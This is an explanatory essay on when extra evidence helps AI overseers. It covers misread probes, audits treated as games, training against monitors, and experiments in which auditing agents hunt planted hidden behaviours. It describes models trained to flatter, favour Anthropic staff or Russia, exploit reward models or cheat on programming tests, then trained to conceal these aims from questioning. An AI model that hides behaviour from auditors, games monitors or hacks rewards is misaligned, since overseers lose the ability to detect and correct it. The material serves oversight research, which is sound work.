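Blackwell's theorem applies only to the ideal loss. Extra data can reduce the ideal loss and still make the overseer's decisions worse overall if the incompatibility cost rises by more.

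The incompatibility cost can be large when one party gathers evidence and another acts on it. In one of Iqbal and Rainforth's simulations, a manufacturer inspects a batch of goods to persuade a sceptical consumer to accept it, and each inspection destroys some of the goods. The consumer suspects four of the batch's 16 zones and wants to be at least 80% sure that the batch is good. An inspection policy designed as if the manufacturer made the final decision sent only 15% of its first five inspections to those zones, and stopped once the manufacturer was satisfied. The consumer then accepted fewer than 1% of batches. The average loss was 0.648, worse than the 0.524 from inspecting at random until the budget ran out. A policy trained on the consumer's rule sent 96% of its early inspections to the suspected zones and had a loss of 0.265.

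Similarly, when a developer prepares evidence for an outside auditor, tests that would answer the developer's own questions may not address the auditor's doubts.

### Evidence taken at face value

An overseer can also make mistakes without believing anything false about error rates. *Game Theory Without Partitions, and Applications to Speculation and Consensus* (Geanakoplos 2021, written in 1989) studies agents that take evidence at face value. They use what a report rules out, but don't consider why they received that report and not another.

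One of his examples works well as an audit. A model is fine with probability 3/7, has flaw 1 with probability 2/7, and has flaw 2 with probability 2/7. Releasing a fine model gains 1, releasing a flawed one loses 1, and holding a model gains nothing. With no further evidence, the overseer should hold every model. Now it gets a tool that lists the flaws it can rule out:

| State | What the tool rules out | What a naive overseer considers possible |
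|---|---|---|
| Fine | Both flaws | Fine |
| Flaw 1 | Flaw 2 | Fine or flaw 1 |
| Flaw 2 | Flaw 1 | Fine or flaw 2 |

An overseer that understands how the tool works can always tell which state the model is in. If the tool rules out only flaw 2, the model must have flaw 1, because the tool would have ruled out both flaws in a fine model. This overseer releases only fine models and gains 3/7 on average. A naive overseer concludes only that flaw 2 is absent, puts the probability that the model is fine at 3/5, and releases it. It does the same when the tool rules out only flaw 1, so it releases every model and loses 1/7 on average, even though all the tool's reports were true.

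Geanakoplos finds three conditions that together guarantee that such an agent does at least as well as someone who has less information but processes it correctly:

- The agent never rules out the true state.
- If the agent knows something, it would also know it in every state that it considers possible.
- Any two sets of possibilities that the evidence can leave either have nothing in common or fit one inside the other.

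If any condition fails, there is some decision in which the agent does worse. The audit example fails the last condition, because "fine or flaw 1" and "fine or flaw 2" overlap but neither contains the other. Similar overlaps mislead the person who glances at Ahmed and Salow's unmarked clock.

Some naive readings do meet all three conditions. Suppose a monitor always raises an alarm when a model is bad and never when it is fine. An overseer that responds to the alarm and never notices its absence will miss evidence that a model is fine, but it will still do at least as well as it would without the monitor.

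### Many readings of the same signal

A misinformed overseer may correct itself once it has enough data, depending on how far its assumed error rates are from the true ones.

Suppose the overseer runs its probe on many prompts for each model, and the results are independent given whether the model is bad or fine. The overseer still believes that the probe fires on 50% of prompts from bad models and 5% from fine ones. So it multiplies its odds that the model is bad by 10 each time the probe fires, and by about 0.53 each time it doesn't.

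If the probe really fires on 20% of prompts from fine models, the overseer will slowly move toward the truth, but after 100 prompts it will still hold about 26% of fine models. If the true rate is 25%, the overseer moves away from the truth. A typical fine model then triggers the probe on 25 of 100 prompts, and the overseer concludes with over 99.9% confidence that the model is bad. Further prompts make it more certain. Someone who knew the correct rates would conclude from the same results that the model was almost certainly fine. The overseer moves away from the truth whenever the true rate is above about 21.8%, because the results then look more like what it expects from a bad model than from a fine one.

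Frick, Iijima and Ishii (2024), in *Welfare Comparisons for Biased Learning*, rank such biases by the harm they do across all decisions. The ranking after one signal can differ from the ranking after many. In a 2021 version of the paper, they show that with many signals, the harm depends on which state the learner's beliefs settle on and how quickly. Faster learning is better if the beliefs settle on the truth, but slower learning is better if they settle on the wrong state, because the learner keeps some useful doubt for longer.

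A modest tendency to take alarms more seriously than clean results can do more harm in the long run than a large but even-handed overreaction. If one overseer doubles the strength of all evidence, by squaring every likelihood ratio, and another slightly exaggerates alarms but reads clean results correctly, the first is more prone to error after one result. But after many results, the first overseer's mistakes in opposite directions cancel out, and its chance of a wrong decision shrinks at the same exponential rate as an unbiased overseer's. The second learns more slowly, however small its asymmetry.

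These results assume that each signal is independent given the state. But a probe that reacts to a model's habitual phrasing may make the same mistake on many prompts. An overseer that treats each firing as independent evidence will overreact, even if it knows the probe's average error rates.

### Probes outside their training conditions

A probe's builders measure its error rates on labelled examples from particular models and kinds of text. The rates may be different on a new model or in longer conversations, and the probe's score wouldn't show the change. If the rates have changed, the overseer is in the same position as the one with the wrong documentation, because its probe behaved like probe C in the builders' tests but now behaves like probe B. In the sandbagging game, for example, double negatives set off deception probes on an honest model.

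In a related experiment, Iqbal and Rainforth trained two classifiers to recognise images of handwritten digits. One was trained mostly on precise measurements of the top of each digit, and the other mostly on precise measurements of the bottom. The researchers then fixed the classifiers and trained separate policies for each to choose which parts of new images to measure. Policies trained for one classifier gave worse results when used with the other. The value of the data depended on what the classifier had learned to use, as well as on what the data revealed about the digit. The experiment didn't involve activations, but the result may also apply to probes, which are fixed classifiers too.

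For the release decision, the overseer can work out how much change in the probe's error rates it can tolerate. Suppose the overseer treats its probe as probe C, which fires on 50% of bad models and 5% of fine ones. If the probe still fires on 50% of bad models, it reduces the loss as long as it fires on fewer than about 9.9% of fine ones, almost double the assumed rate. If the false alarm rate stays at 5%, the hit rate can fall to about 25% before the probe does harm. Rough error rates are therefore enough to justify using the probe, provided the overseer has some reason to think they still hold to within a factor of about two.

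A probe with lower documented error rates can do more damage. Suppose the documentation gives a hit rate of 90% and a false alarm rate of 5%. The overseer should then follow the probe even when it contradicts the behavioural test. If the probe doesn't fire on a model that the test flagged, the probability that the model is bad falls from 0.40 to 0.066, so the overseer releases it. If the documentation is accurate, the loss is 0.085. But if the probe never fires on a new family of models, the overseer will release all of them and lose 0.40, the same as with no test. Probe C would do no harm if it never fired, because the overseer never releases a flagged model on the grounds that probe C didn't fire.

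### Could the overseer just ignore the signal?

If the probe makes decisions worse, the overseer can ignore it and return to a loss of 0.25, but only if it knows that it should. By its own calculation, ignoring the probe would raise its loss from 0.2105 to 0.25. Braghieri and Geanakoplos both assume that their agents don't suspect their own mistakes. Geanakoplos notes that an agent that understood its errors would use the pattern of its own evidence to work out what it had missed.

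The overseer may also fail to look for evidence that would change its mind. *Learning to Outgrow a Theory* (2026) proves this for a learner that always runs the experiment from which it expects to learn most. The learner's theory has one unknown quantity. The theory correctly describes a first experiment, which gives noisy measurements of that quantity, but wrongly treats a second experiment as unrelated to the quantity. The learner always expects to learn something from repeating the first experiment and nothing from running the second, so it never finds the error. Similarly, an overseer that is certain of its probe's error rates expects to learn nothing from running the probe on models already known to be fine.

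The paper's remedy is to consider a specific change to the theory and look for the experiment that would best distinguish the changed theory from the current one. For the overseer, the change might be a higher false alarm rate. The overseer already has some relevant evidence: probe C should fire on 9.5% of models, but the overseer's probe fires on 23%. The overseer could explain the difference by supposing that 40% of models are bad, but then the behavioural test should flag 30% of models, and it flags only 15%.

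An overseer can include its doubts about its probe in the calculation. If the probe works like probe C, acting when it fires on an unflagged model reduces the loss by 0.0395. If the probe has come to work like probe B, doing so increases the loss by 0.082. It is therefore better to ignore these firings if the chance that the probe has changed in this way is above about one in three. Moving each estimate only halfway from the test's posterior towards the one in the documentation has the same effect here. The estimate for an unflagged model on which the probe fires becomes 0.189, just below the threshold, so the overseer releases the model. Ignoring the firings avoids the harm from a bad probe, but it also gives up all the benefit of a good one.

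## What changes when those being overseen respond to being seen?

Ignoring a distrusted signal restores an overseer's old loss only if nobody has changed their behavior because the overseer has it. A developer that expects an auditor to run a certain probe may build its next model differently, whether or not the auditor reads the result. The state then depends partly on what the overseer can see, so the theorems about a single decision maker no longer apply. Game theory, which studies decisions that affect one another, offers a similar guarantee that extra information won't hurt whoever receives it, but only for pure conflict and not in general.

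### Pure conflict

In a two-player zero-sum game, where one player's gain is always the other's loss, extra information never hurts the player who gets it. Each player has a strategy, possibly a random one, that guarantees a certain average payoff whatever the opponent does. A player who receives a signal can ignore it and still guarantee that payoff, however the opponent reacts.

The guarantee covers a signal that only one player receives. *What restrictions do Bayesian games impose on the value of information?* (Lehrer and Rosenberg, 2003) shows why this matters with an example, retold here as an inspection. An adversary hides a flaw in component A or component B of a system, and the overseer has time to search only one. A search of A always finds a flaw that is there, but a search of B depends on a tool that works half the time.

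| Who knows whether the tool works | Chance that the overseer finds the flaw |
|---|---|
| Nobody | 1/3 |
| The overseer only | 1/2 |
| Both | 1/4 |

An overseer that alone knows whether the tool works searches B when it does and A when it doesn't, so it finds the flaw half the time wherever the adversary put it. If the adversary also knows, it hides the flaw in B whenever the tool is broken, and the overseer never finds it. When the tool works, each side picks a component at random and the overseer succeeds half the time. An overseer whose adversary also knows whether the tool works does worse than one in a game where neither side knows.

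*Comparison of Information Structures for Zero-Sum Games and a Partial Converse* (Hogeboom-Burr and Yüksel, 2021) extends a theorem by Pęski that ranks information structures by their value to a player in zero-sum games. If the players' signals are independent given the state, one structure is at least as good for a player as another in every such game if and only if it gives that player a signal at least as informative in the Blackwell order and the opponent a signal at most as informative. An auditor who gains access but has to publish its methods may improve both its own signal and its opponent's, and the theorem doesn't rank that change.

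A model that deliberately hides a behaviour may be close to a pure opponent of the overseer. A developer usually isn't, because a harmful release hurts it too, even if it disagrees with the overseer about the value of caution.

### When interests partly overlap

Outside zero-sum games, more information can leave every player worse off. Hogeboom-Burr and Yüksel describe a card game from Bassan and colleagues. One player guesses aloud whether a card is red or black, and then the other guesses. If they name the same colour, each gets $2, whether or not they are right. If they name different colours, the player who is right gets $6 and the other gets nothing.

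When neither player has seen the card, the second always names the opposite colour to the first, and each expects $3. When both have seen it, both name the true colour and get $2 each. They would be better off if both could forget the card, but neither can safely act as if they had. If the first player named the wrong colour, the second would name the right one and take the $6.

*Positive value of information in games* identifies a class of games in which extra information can't leave any player worse off. In these games, one combination of payoffs is at least as good for everyone as any other they could reach with the extra information, so the players have no conflict over which outcome they want. For any set of possible payoffs without such a combination, there is a game in which some player prefers an outcome reached with less information.

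Hirshleifer (1971), in *The Private and Social Value of Information*, found a related problem in markets. Suppose one farmer's land yields a crop only in wet years and another's only in dry years. Before anyone knows the weather, the two can agree to share whatever grows. Once a reliable forecast is public, the lucky farmer has no reason to share. Hirshleifer concluded that risk-averse traders would pay an expert not to announce the outcome before they had traded.

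He also showed that news can benefit a trader who alone learns it, but benefit no one if everyone learns it. In his numerical example, traders are identical and can only exchange goods. A trader who privately learns which harvest is coming raises their expected utility from 9.54 to 10.21. If everyone learns it, prices change, but each trader ends up holding the same goods as before and utility stays at 9.54. Public news does have social value once people can change what they produce. An audit that stops bad releases has that kind of value, but one would have to weigh that against any insurance that publishing the audit makes impossible.

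Some of these harms come from what the other players know. Bertschinger, Jost and colleagues point to games where moving first is an advantage and seeing the first player's move hurts the second player, because the first player can use the move as pressure only if the second sees it. Neyman (1991), in *The positive value of information*, objects that such comparisons are between two different games. He places both situations inside one larger game and proves that if only one player's information improves, that player can't end up worse off. On this view, looking in secret can't leave an overseer worse off, and the risk comes from others knowing that it can look, as they usually do when a law or published agreement grants the access.

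### Public findings and private knowledge

When an overseer publishes its findings, the people who receive them already know different things. *Comparison of Oracles* (Lagziel, Lehrer and Wang, 2025) models this situation with an "oracle", a source that has some information about the state of the world and makes public announcements to players who have private information.

In their example, two banks must each borrow money either today or tomorrow, and borrowing will be expensive on one of those days. If both know which day is cheap, both borrow that day, compete for the same lenders and earn $10 million each. If only Bank 1 knows, there is an equilibrium in which Bank 2 picks a day at random. On average, Bank 1 then earns $17.5 million and Bank 2 earns $4.5 million.

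A public announcement can create this inequality. The oracle announces which of two economic scenarios holds but doesn't name the cheap day. Bank 1 can work out the day by combining the announcement with its own data. Bank 2 already knew the scenario, and in one of the two it still can't tell which day is cheap. A published audit could work the same way if it completed what a developer already partly knew but told outsiders nothing they could use.

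Lagziel and colleagues say that one oracle dominates another if, in every game, it can bring about the same set of equilibrium outcomes as any announcement rule the other might use. If announcements aren't random, an oracle can dominate another without having finer information, because the players may already know what it can't tell them. If announcements can be random, dominance depends on what is common knowledge, meaning what everyone knows, knows that everyone knows, and so on. When the players have no common knowledge about the state beyond the list of possibilities, one oracle dominates another exactly when its information is at least as fine. When common knowledge divides the states into more than two groups, no complete rule is known. So one can't rank two published audits across all games from their contents alone, whereas Blackwell's theorem does rank signals that way for a single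 reader.

### Threats and commitment

A large part of economics deals with someone who hires another to do a job and can't fully observe the work. Economists call the first party the *principal* and the second the *agent*. In 1979 Bengt Holmström worked out when a further signal helps the principal write a better incentive contract. Under his *informativeness principle*, it helps exactly when it is not redundant as evidence about the agent's effort. If x is the result that the contract already uses, y is the further signal and a is the effort, then y is redundant when

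P(x, y | a) = g(x, y) × h(x | a)

Effort then affects the probabilities only through x, so y adds nothing once x is known. A signal can pass this test without measuring effort directly. Suppose a company pays a contractor according to how many security incidents the company has in a year. The number of incidents at other companies doesn't depend on this contractor's effort, but it shows how dangerous the year was, so it helps separate effort from luck.

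Holmström's principle assumes that the principal can commit to a contract that sets rewards and penalties before the work starts, and then apply them afterwards. *Arm's Length Relationships* (Crémer, 1995) argues that when information about an agent's performance is easier to obtain, the principal can find it harder to commit to threats, which weakens the agent's incentives.

A small example with invented figures shows how. Half of all agents are able. An able agent succeeds with probability 0.5, or 0.9 if it makes an effort that reduces its payoff by 2. Other agents succeed with probability 0.1 whatever they do. A success is worth 10 to the principal. After the first of two periods, the principal either keeps the agent or replaces it with a new one picked at random. Keeping the job is worth 6 to the agent.

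Suppose the principal sees only results and keeps the agents who succeed. Effort raises an able agent's chance of keeping the job by 0.4. Keeping the job is worth 6, so the expected gain is 0.4 × 6 = 2.4. Effort lowers the agent's payoff by only 2, so able agents work. The threat to dismiss agents who fail is credible because nine in ten of them are not able. In the last period, when there is no job left to keep, nobody makes an effort, and an agent who failed earlier would succeed 14% of the time, compared with 30% for a new agent.

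Now suppose the principal also sees ability. An able agent succeeds 50% of the time in the last period even without effort, so the principal would rather keep one who has failed than take a chance on a replacement. Able agents know this, and none of them works. The principal's average earnings are:

| What the principal sees | First period | Second period | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 3.0 | 3.0 | 6.0 |
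| Results | 5.0 | 3.8 | 8.8 |
| Results and ability | 3.0 | 4.0 | 7.0 |
| Results and ability, with a binding threat | 5.0 | 3.9 | 8.9 |

Seeing ability improves the choice of whom to keep, which adds 0.2, but the loss of effort subtracts 2. In the last row, the principal has committed in advance to dismiss even able agents who fail, and the extra signal helps a little, as Holmström's principle would suggest. Without such a commitment, the principal can't get the 8.8 back by promising to ignore ability, because once an able agent has failed, keeping the promise would leave it 2 worse off.

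Closer inspection could weaken a government's threat to drop an AI supplier. A government that sees only incidents can credibly threaten to drop the supplier after a serious one. But if inspection shows that the supplier is still better than any alternative, the supplier may conclude that the government won't carry out the threat. Access can also affect how much an agent volunteers. *Arm's-Length Relationships without Moral Hazard* (Crémer, 2010) shows that cutting the flow of information can strengthen an agent's incentive to reveal what it privately knows.

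### Watching the work or the results

An agent may also work as hard as ever but stop using its own judgement. Prat (2005) shows in *The Wrong Kind of Transparency* that this can happen when the principal watches the agent's actions as well as their results.

Prat's example can be told as an expert's choice between two repairs, A and B, each of which is right half the time. The expert gets a private hint about which to choose. Half of all experts are able, and although none knows whether they are, all want to look able. An able expert's hint is always correct when A is right, but correct only half the time when B is right. Other experts' hints are correct half the time in either case.

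If the overseer sees only whether the repair worked, a success raises the probability that the expert is able from 1/2 to 3/5, and a failure lowers it to 1/3. Experts therefore do best by following their hints, and the repair works five times out of eight.

Suppose the overseer also sees which repair the expert chose. If experts went on following their hints, the overseer would judge them as follows:

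| | A was right | B was right |
|---|---|---|
| Expert chose A | 2/3 able | 1/2 able |
| Expert chose B | 0 able | 1/2 able |

Choosing A never looks worse than choosing B and sometimes looks much better, so an expert whose hint points to B will choose A anyway. At best, every expert then chooses the same repair, which works only half the time. The overseer also learns nothing about which experts are able, so the extra observation has made both the repairs and the evaluation of experts worse.

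The harm depends on how lopsided the experts' skill is. If able experts misjudged at most a quarter of the cases that call for B, instead of half, they would follow their hints even when watched, and the overseer would gain from seeing their choices. Prat finds that concealment is most useful beforehand exactly when looking afterwards would be most informative. An overseer that plans not to look therefore needs some way to bind itself to that plan.

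Prat also finds that an overseer who sees results more often can watch choices more often without causing conformity, because an expert who picks the fashionable repair is more likely to be found out when it fails. The same might apply to AI agents trained to win approval. If the overseer reads an agent's plans but rarely learns how they turned out, the agent has more reason to write plans that look right.

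Recorded evidence can have a similar effect on people. Kuvalekar, Ramos and Schneider (2022), in *The Wrong Kind of Information*, model an agent who decides whether to start a risky project, using one signal that a court can later check and another that it can't. If the project fails, the court tries to work out whether the agent was reckless. Well-meaning agents then become reluctant to go against the checkable signal, even when their other evidence justifies it. Making the checkable signal more precise can increase this caution so much that decisions get worse overall, whereas making the other signal more precise always improves them. A safety team could face the same problem if a probe's alarm is on record but the team's reasons for thinking it false come from experience that is hard to document.

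### Keeping signals out of training

Developers can respond to oversight by changing the model. Training a model against a monitor can make the monitored signal less informative, because the training rewards whatever lowers the monitor's score, whether or not the model's behaviour improves. A developer with a good probe therefore has to choose between using it to improve the model and saving it to check the result.

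The release decision gives a sense of what is at stake. With the behavioural test and probe C, the overseer's loss is 0.2105. Suppose the developer uses the probe in training, and afterwards it never fires on any model. That is a pessimistic assumption, but it makes the comparison simple. The overseer has only the test left. If a share p of models is still bad, its loss is

0.1 × (1 − p) + 0.4 × 4 × p = 0.1 + 1.5p

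If training fixes none of the bad models, their share, p, is still 0.1 and the loss is 0.25. The loss falls to 0.2105 when p is about 0.074. Training on the probe is therefore worthwhile only if it fixes more than about 26% of the bad models, assuming the test's error rates stay the same.

The better a probe is, the more the overseer loses when training uses it up. A probe that fires on 90% of bad models and 5% of fine ones gives a loss of 0.085 if the developer keeps it out of training. If training uses up the probe, it has to cure about 79% of the bad models to match that loss, which would leave so few that the overseer should release every model. A better probe might also be a better training tool, so these figures don't show that developers should always keep signals out of training. But a developer that trains on a probe needs to know how many models it has cured, and it can no longer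 find out from the probe, though it might from a signal that played no part in training.

A signal held back from training is useful only to the extent that training on other signals leaves it intact. Two probes that measure nearly the same thing may fail together, so a developer that trains on one and holds back the other could have less protection than it thinks. A behavioural test and a probe are a safer pair if they make different mistakes, but an overseer can't assume that they do. It would have to measure their error rates again after training, on models whose state it knows.

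Holding a signal back also requires commitment, for much the same reason as in Crémer's argument. When a reserved probe fires shortly before a release, the developer has an expensive model with a suspected flaw, and the quickest response may be to train until the probe stops firing. The developer might have preferred a rule against this before training started, but once the probe fires, it has a reason to break the rule. An outside auditor that keeps the probe to itself removes the temptation. Each result the auditor reports still reveals some information about the probe, since a developer that submits many versions and keeps the one that passes is selecting on the probe without seeing it.

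Keeping a probe secret also prevents outsiders from checking its error rates, and an overseer that believes the wrong error rates can do worse with the probe than without it. An auditor could publish the method and withhold the particular examples and weights, but that protects the probe's signal only if training against a similar probe doesn't also degrade that signal.

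## What happened when auditing agents were given tools that read internals?

To measure what a tool adds to an audit, researchers need to repeat the audit many times with and without the tool, on models whose hidden behaviour they already know. *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) did this with 56 language models and an AI agent as the auditor. Some tools that read or changed the models' internals helped, but one cut the agent's success rate by more than a third, and on average these tools made almost no difference.

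### Models with something to hide

All 56 models are versions of Llama 3.3, an open model with 70 billion parameters, and play a fictional assistant called PRISM-4. Each has one of 14 hidden behaviours. Some behaviours appear in almost every conversation, such as flattering the user or encouraging emotional attachment. Others appear only in certain circumstances. One is giving Anthropic employees nothing but positive feedback, and another is favouring Russia's interests in policy discussions.

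The researchers planted each behaviour in two ways. They trained half of the models, the *transcript models*, on 6,000 conversations each, 3,000 of which showed the behaviour. They trained the other half, the *document models*, on 40,000 invented documents about tests in which PRISM-4 had shown the behaviour.

At first, document models admitted the behaviour when questioned on about 51% of test prompts and transcript models on about 9%, Sheshadri and colleagues reported in a March 2026 blog post. A model that confesses readily is a poor stand-in for one that conceals its aims, so the researchers then trained the models to hide the behaviour. The weaker method, supervised fine-tuning, had them imitate answers with the confessions edited out. The stronger method, KTO, also used the original confessions as examples of what to avoid. Each behaviour therefore exists in four models, one for each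 combination of planting method and secrecy training.

### The investigator and its tools

The investigator, an AI agent running on Anthropic's small model Claude Haiku 4.5, questioned and tested target models to find hidden behaviour. In every run, it could chat with the target and add to the target's instructions. After writing 25,000 tokens (words or parts of words), not counting tool output, it had to make ten guesses about the hidden behaviour. A run succeeded if another language model judged any of them correct. The agent investigated each target 16 times with each of 13 sets of tools, for a total of 896 runs per set.

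One set was chat alone. Four others added a black-box tool:

- **Prefilling:** the agent writes the opening words of the target's answer, and the target continues from there.
- **User sampling:** the target writes the user's next message instead of its own.
- **Text completion:** the target continues a piece of plain text outside any conversation.
- **Petri transcripts:** the agent can read 50 conversations, and summaries of them, in which an automated tester called Petri had tried to provoke bad behaviour.

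Three more sets added an assisted version of prefilling, user sampling or text completion. In these, a helper model wrote 20 or 100 varied prompts at a time, and the tool ran them all on the target and returned the answers.

The last five sets added white-box tools. Three of these read activations: a sparse autoencoder, an activation-oracle verbalizer, and the *logit lens*, which converts activations from partway through the network into the words they would produce at the end. The other two used *steering*, which adds a fixed list of numbers to the target's activations to change how it answers. One steered the target towards honesty, and the other towards the activations of a model that has begun to confess.

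### Results

| Tool added to chat | Successful runs |
|---|---|
| None | 35.5% |
| Text completion with a helper | 58.0% |
| User sampling with a helper | 53.2% |
| Prefilling with a helper | 51.6% |
| Any of these three without a helper | 34.5–35.0% |
| Petri transcripts | 30.9% |
| Steering towards honesty (white-box) | 22.3% |

With 896 runs per set, chance alone could shift a result by a point or two, so the agent's results with the unassisted tools were about the same as with chat alone. The agent did far better once a helper wrote the prompts.

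Part of the helper's advantage may come from how the researchers built the models. Text completion found the behaviour in 86.6% of runs on document models with weaker secrecy training and 82.6% on those with stronger training. These models had learned their behaviour from documents, so prompting them to continue a document came close to prompting them to repeat what they were trained on. The gains were much smaller on transcript models and largely disappeared when the secrecy training was strong.

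The effect of the white-box tools also depended on the training. This is how the average success rate with the five tools compared with chat alone:

| Group of 14 models | Change with white-box tools |
|---|---|
| Documents, weaker secrecy training | 6.7 points higher (40.2% to 46.9%) |
| Transcripts, weaker secrecy training | Less than 1 point |
| Documents, stronger secrecy training | 3.5 points lower |
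| Transcripts, stronger secrecy training | 3.8 points lower |

The four groups are the same size, so the gains and losses almost cancel out. Honesty steering causes much of the loss. The other four white-box tools average about three points above chat alone. The chat-only figure for each group comes from 224 runs, so the two declines of under four points may partly be chance, but the 13-point decline with honesty steering is too large to be explained by chance. On the transcript models with stronger secrecy training, nine of the twelve added tools lowered the success rate, and none raised it by more than 2.1 points.

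White-box tools did sometimes reveal what chat missed. One hidden behaviour was scepticism about AI regulation, which the model expressed only when a conversation turned to specific laws. On the document model with weaker secrecy training, the agent found this in 1 of 16 runs with chat alone and in 8 of 16 with the sparse autoencoder. The autoencoder listed features connected with AI governance, regulation and criticism of government, and the agent then asked about AI policy until the bias appeared. With the activation oracle, the agent found the bias in 14 of 16 runs. However, it found the bias in 15 of 16 runs with either text completion or prefilling with a helper, and neither of those tools reads internals.

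None of the white-box tools helped with the models that favoured Anthropic's researchers. User sampling with a helper, in which the target has to write a user's message, exposed one of these models in 15 of 16 runs and another in 14 of 16. The targets often invented users who worked at Anthropic, and the agent then tested how the target treated people from different companies.

### Why an ideal agent could not do worse

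Every set of tools included chat, so an ideal agent would have done at least as well with any set as with chat alone, apart from chance. It could have ignored the new tool, sent the same messages and made the same ten guesses. This was true even of steering, because the steering tool returned the target's normal answer along with the steered one.

*Pando* (Zhong, Muhamed and colleagues, 2026) proves a version of this for an auditor who tries to predict a model's yes-or-no decisions. Its limits on the gain from a white-box signal are much like those that Anwar and colleagues found for AI monitors. So where a tool lowered the success rate by more than chance can explain, the cause was how the agent used the tool.

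### The tool-to-agent gap

Sheshadri and colleagues also tested the tools without an agent. They ran each tool on the targets and asked a language model that had been told the hidden behaviour whether the output pointed to it. Some tools did well on this test but did not improve the agent's results, which the researchers call the *tool-to-agent gap*. The test is easier than an audit, because a model that already has the answer only has to recognise a clue. The researchers give three explanations for the gap, each corresponding to a different way the premises behind the argument for more access can fail.

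Agents often ignored useful tools. In two-thirds of the runs that offered unassisted text completion, the agent never called it. Some behaviours in document models appeared reliably when a helper wrote the prompts, but the agent found them in only about 15% of runs when it wrote its own. It also used prefilling badly, often supplying an opening the target would probably have written anyway. In these cases the overseer can't do the work needed to get a signal from its tool, and the same access is far more valuable when a helper does that work. Leaving a tool unused did little harm, though, since success stayed within about a point of the chat-only result.

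Other tools distracted the agent from asking questions that would have worked. Agents that read Petri's summaries questioned the target about a third as often as agents with chat alone. Half of them used those questions to follow up ideas from the summaries, such as self-preservation, that agents with chat alone almost never raised. Most of Petri's standard scenarios are about sabotage, which had little to do with the planted behaviours. The summaries helped the agent find one behaviour, deferring to users who are wrong, in 41 of 64 runs instead of 17. But it found another, withholding information to protect animals, in 37 runs instead of 60. This contradicts the premise that the overseer can ignore a signal without doing worse. The summaries did not count towards the agent's 25,000-token limit, so it could have read them and still questioned the target almost as much as an agent with chat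 alone.

Honesty steering also led the agent to misread its evidence. Steered models often falsely confessed to misbehaviour. The agent noticed that the steered and normal answers differed, and spent its time pursuing the difference as a lead. An agent that knew how often steering produces false confessions would have given them less weight. The agent made the same mistake as the overseer who reads probe B as probe C, and it too ended up worse off than it would have been with no signal.

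In other runs, the agent had good evidence but could not turn it into the right guess. One planted behaviour was cheating on impossible programming problems by writing code that only reproduces the expected test results. The sparse autoencoder's output included a feature for the input and output formats of competitive programming problems, which is a strong hint to anyone who knows the answer. The agent asked general questions about puzzles and code but never tested for the cheating. This evidence had little usable information for Haiku 4.5, although a better investigator might have used it. Agents also misread black-box evidence. Petri's summaries of one model described its enthusiasm growing over a conversation, which was the planted behaviour, but agents took it for ordinary flattery.

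The secrecy training may also have violated the assumption that those being overseen don't react to oversight. It targeted only what the models wrote under questioning, yet the white-box tools stopped helping on models given the stronger version of the training. The experiment doesn't show whether the training caused this by changing the models' activations.

### Internals or training data?

In an earlier auditing game with human players, success appeared to depend on how much access a team had. In 2025 Marks and colleagues at Anthropic trained a model to exploit flaws in reward models, which score a language model's answers during training, and to conceal that it was doing so. Four teams looked for the hidden objective without knowing what it was, and three found it. Those three had the model's weights and samples of its training data, while the fourth could only query the model through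 an interface, according to VentureBeat's *Anthropic researchers forced Claude to become deceptive*.

The winning teams had both the weights and the data, so the result can't show which of the two mattered. People can't replay such a game once they know the answer, which is one reason Taylor and colleagues could not estimate detection rates for their sandbagging game. AI agents can start fresh each time, so in 2025 Bricken and colleagues at Anthropic gave the same target to an investigator agent. A single agent won 13% of the time, and it often failed because it fixated on an early idea. When the researchers ran many agents in parallel and combined their findings, the rate rose to 42%. They had used this game while developing the agent, so it might do worse on an unfamiliar one.

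The agents relied mainly on interpretability tools and on a search engine for the target's training data. The target had learned about the flaws from invented documents describing a study at the University of Oxford. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues report that Bricken's agents could win with a sparse autoencoder trained on the target's own training data, but failed with one whose training data lacked the invented documents. The successful autoencoder may therefore have given the agents an indirect way to search the same documents as the search engine.

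To test whether internals could be enough, Fraser-Taliente and colleagues repeated the game with Claude Sonnet 4.6 as the investigator and gave it no access to the training data. They trained their verbalizer and a new sparse autoencoder only on general text. Anthropic reports that agents with the verbalizer found the hidden objective 12% to 15% of the time, while agents without it succeeded less than 3% of the time, even with other interpretability tools. In a typical success, the agent asked for a recipe, noticed that the target had added chocolate for no reason, and applied the verbalizer to the answer. The resulting description mentioned known biases in reward models, which explained the added chocolate.

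This is good evidence that access to internals can help an overseer, although the tool needed a lot of preparation. The verbalizer began as a copy of the target, so its weights already contained whatever the target had learned from the documents. It also had to read the right part of the network. A version trained on activations from two-thirds of the way through often named individual habits but did not mention reward models. The verbalizer helped agents find the cause of the target's habits, but it did not help them find significantly more of the habits.

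In one case from the same experiment, agents with more data to search succeeded less often. Some agents could search only the text from the first stage of training, which contained the invented documents, while others could also search all the data from later stages. The agents with all the data seemed to assume that misalignment comes from the later stages, and they mostly searched there. The agents with only the first-stage text often searched for "reward model" or something similar and found the documents almost at once. The verbalizer didn't help these agents and was almost a distraction.

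### Stronger investigators

An investigator more capable than Haiku 4.5 should choose tools and interpret their output better, but later experiments with stronger models suggest that this solves only part of the problem.

Zhong and colleagues put each tool's output directly into the investigator's prompt so that the investigator could not overlook it. They trained 720 versions of a small Gemma model, each to make yes-or-no decisions by its own secret rule. A rule about buying cars might depend on one to four of the ten facts listed for each car. The investigator, GPT-5.1, saw ten of a model's decisions, with or without a tool's output for the same ten cases, and had to work out the rule. Another model then applied GPT-5.1's proposed rule to new cases. For the Gemma models that had learned to explain their decisions truthfully, getting them to do so worked at least as well as any white-box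 tool.

When the explanations were missing or false, tools based on gradients raised accuracy by 3 to 5 percentage points. The logit lens, sparse autoencoders and a method that traces the network's internal circuits brought no reliable benefit. The analysis by Zhong and colleagues suggests that this is because gradients show which facts would change the decision if they were different, whereas the other tools mostly revealed which facts were in the input. GPT-5.1 already had access to those facts, so much of the other tools' output was redundant.

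*Would this change your answer?* (Karvonen, Ong and colleagues, 2026) studied odd behaviours that models picked up without anyone planting them, unlike the planted behaviours in AuditBench and *Pando*. In one case, 26 of 30 answers from Gemma 3 misdescribed the range of a short function that generates random numbers. When the researchers renamed the function's inputs from "max" and "min" to "a" and "b", the error appeared in only 1 of 30. They collected many such cases and asked a predictor agent whether a given edit to the prompt would change the behaviour. The agent could read the original conversation and, in some conditions, call an activation oracle, a two-model verbalizer or a sparse autoencoder up to five times.

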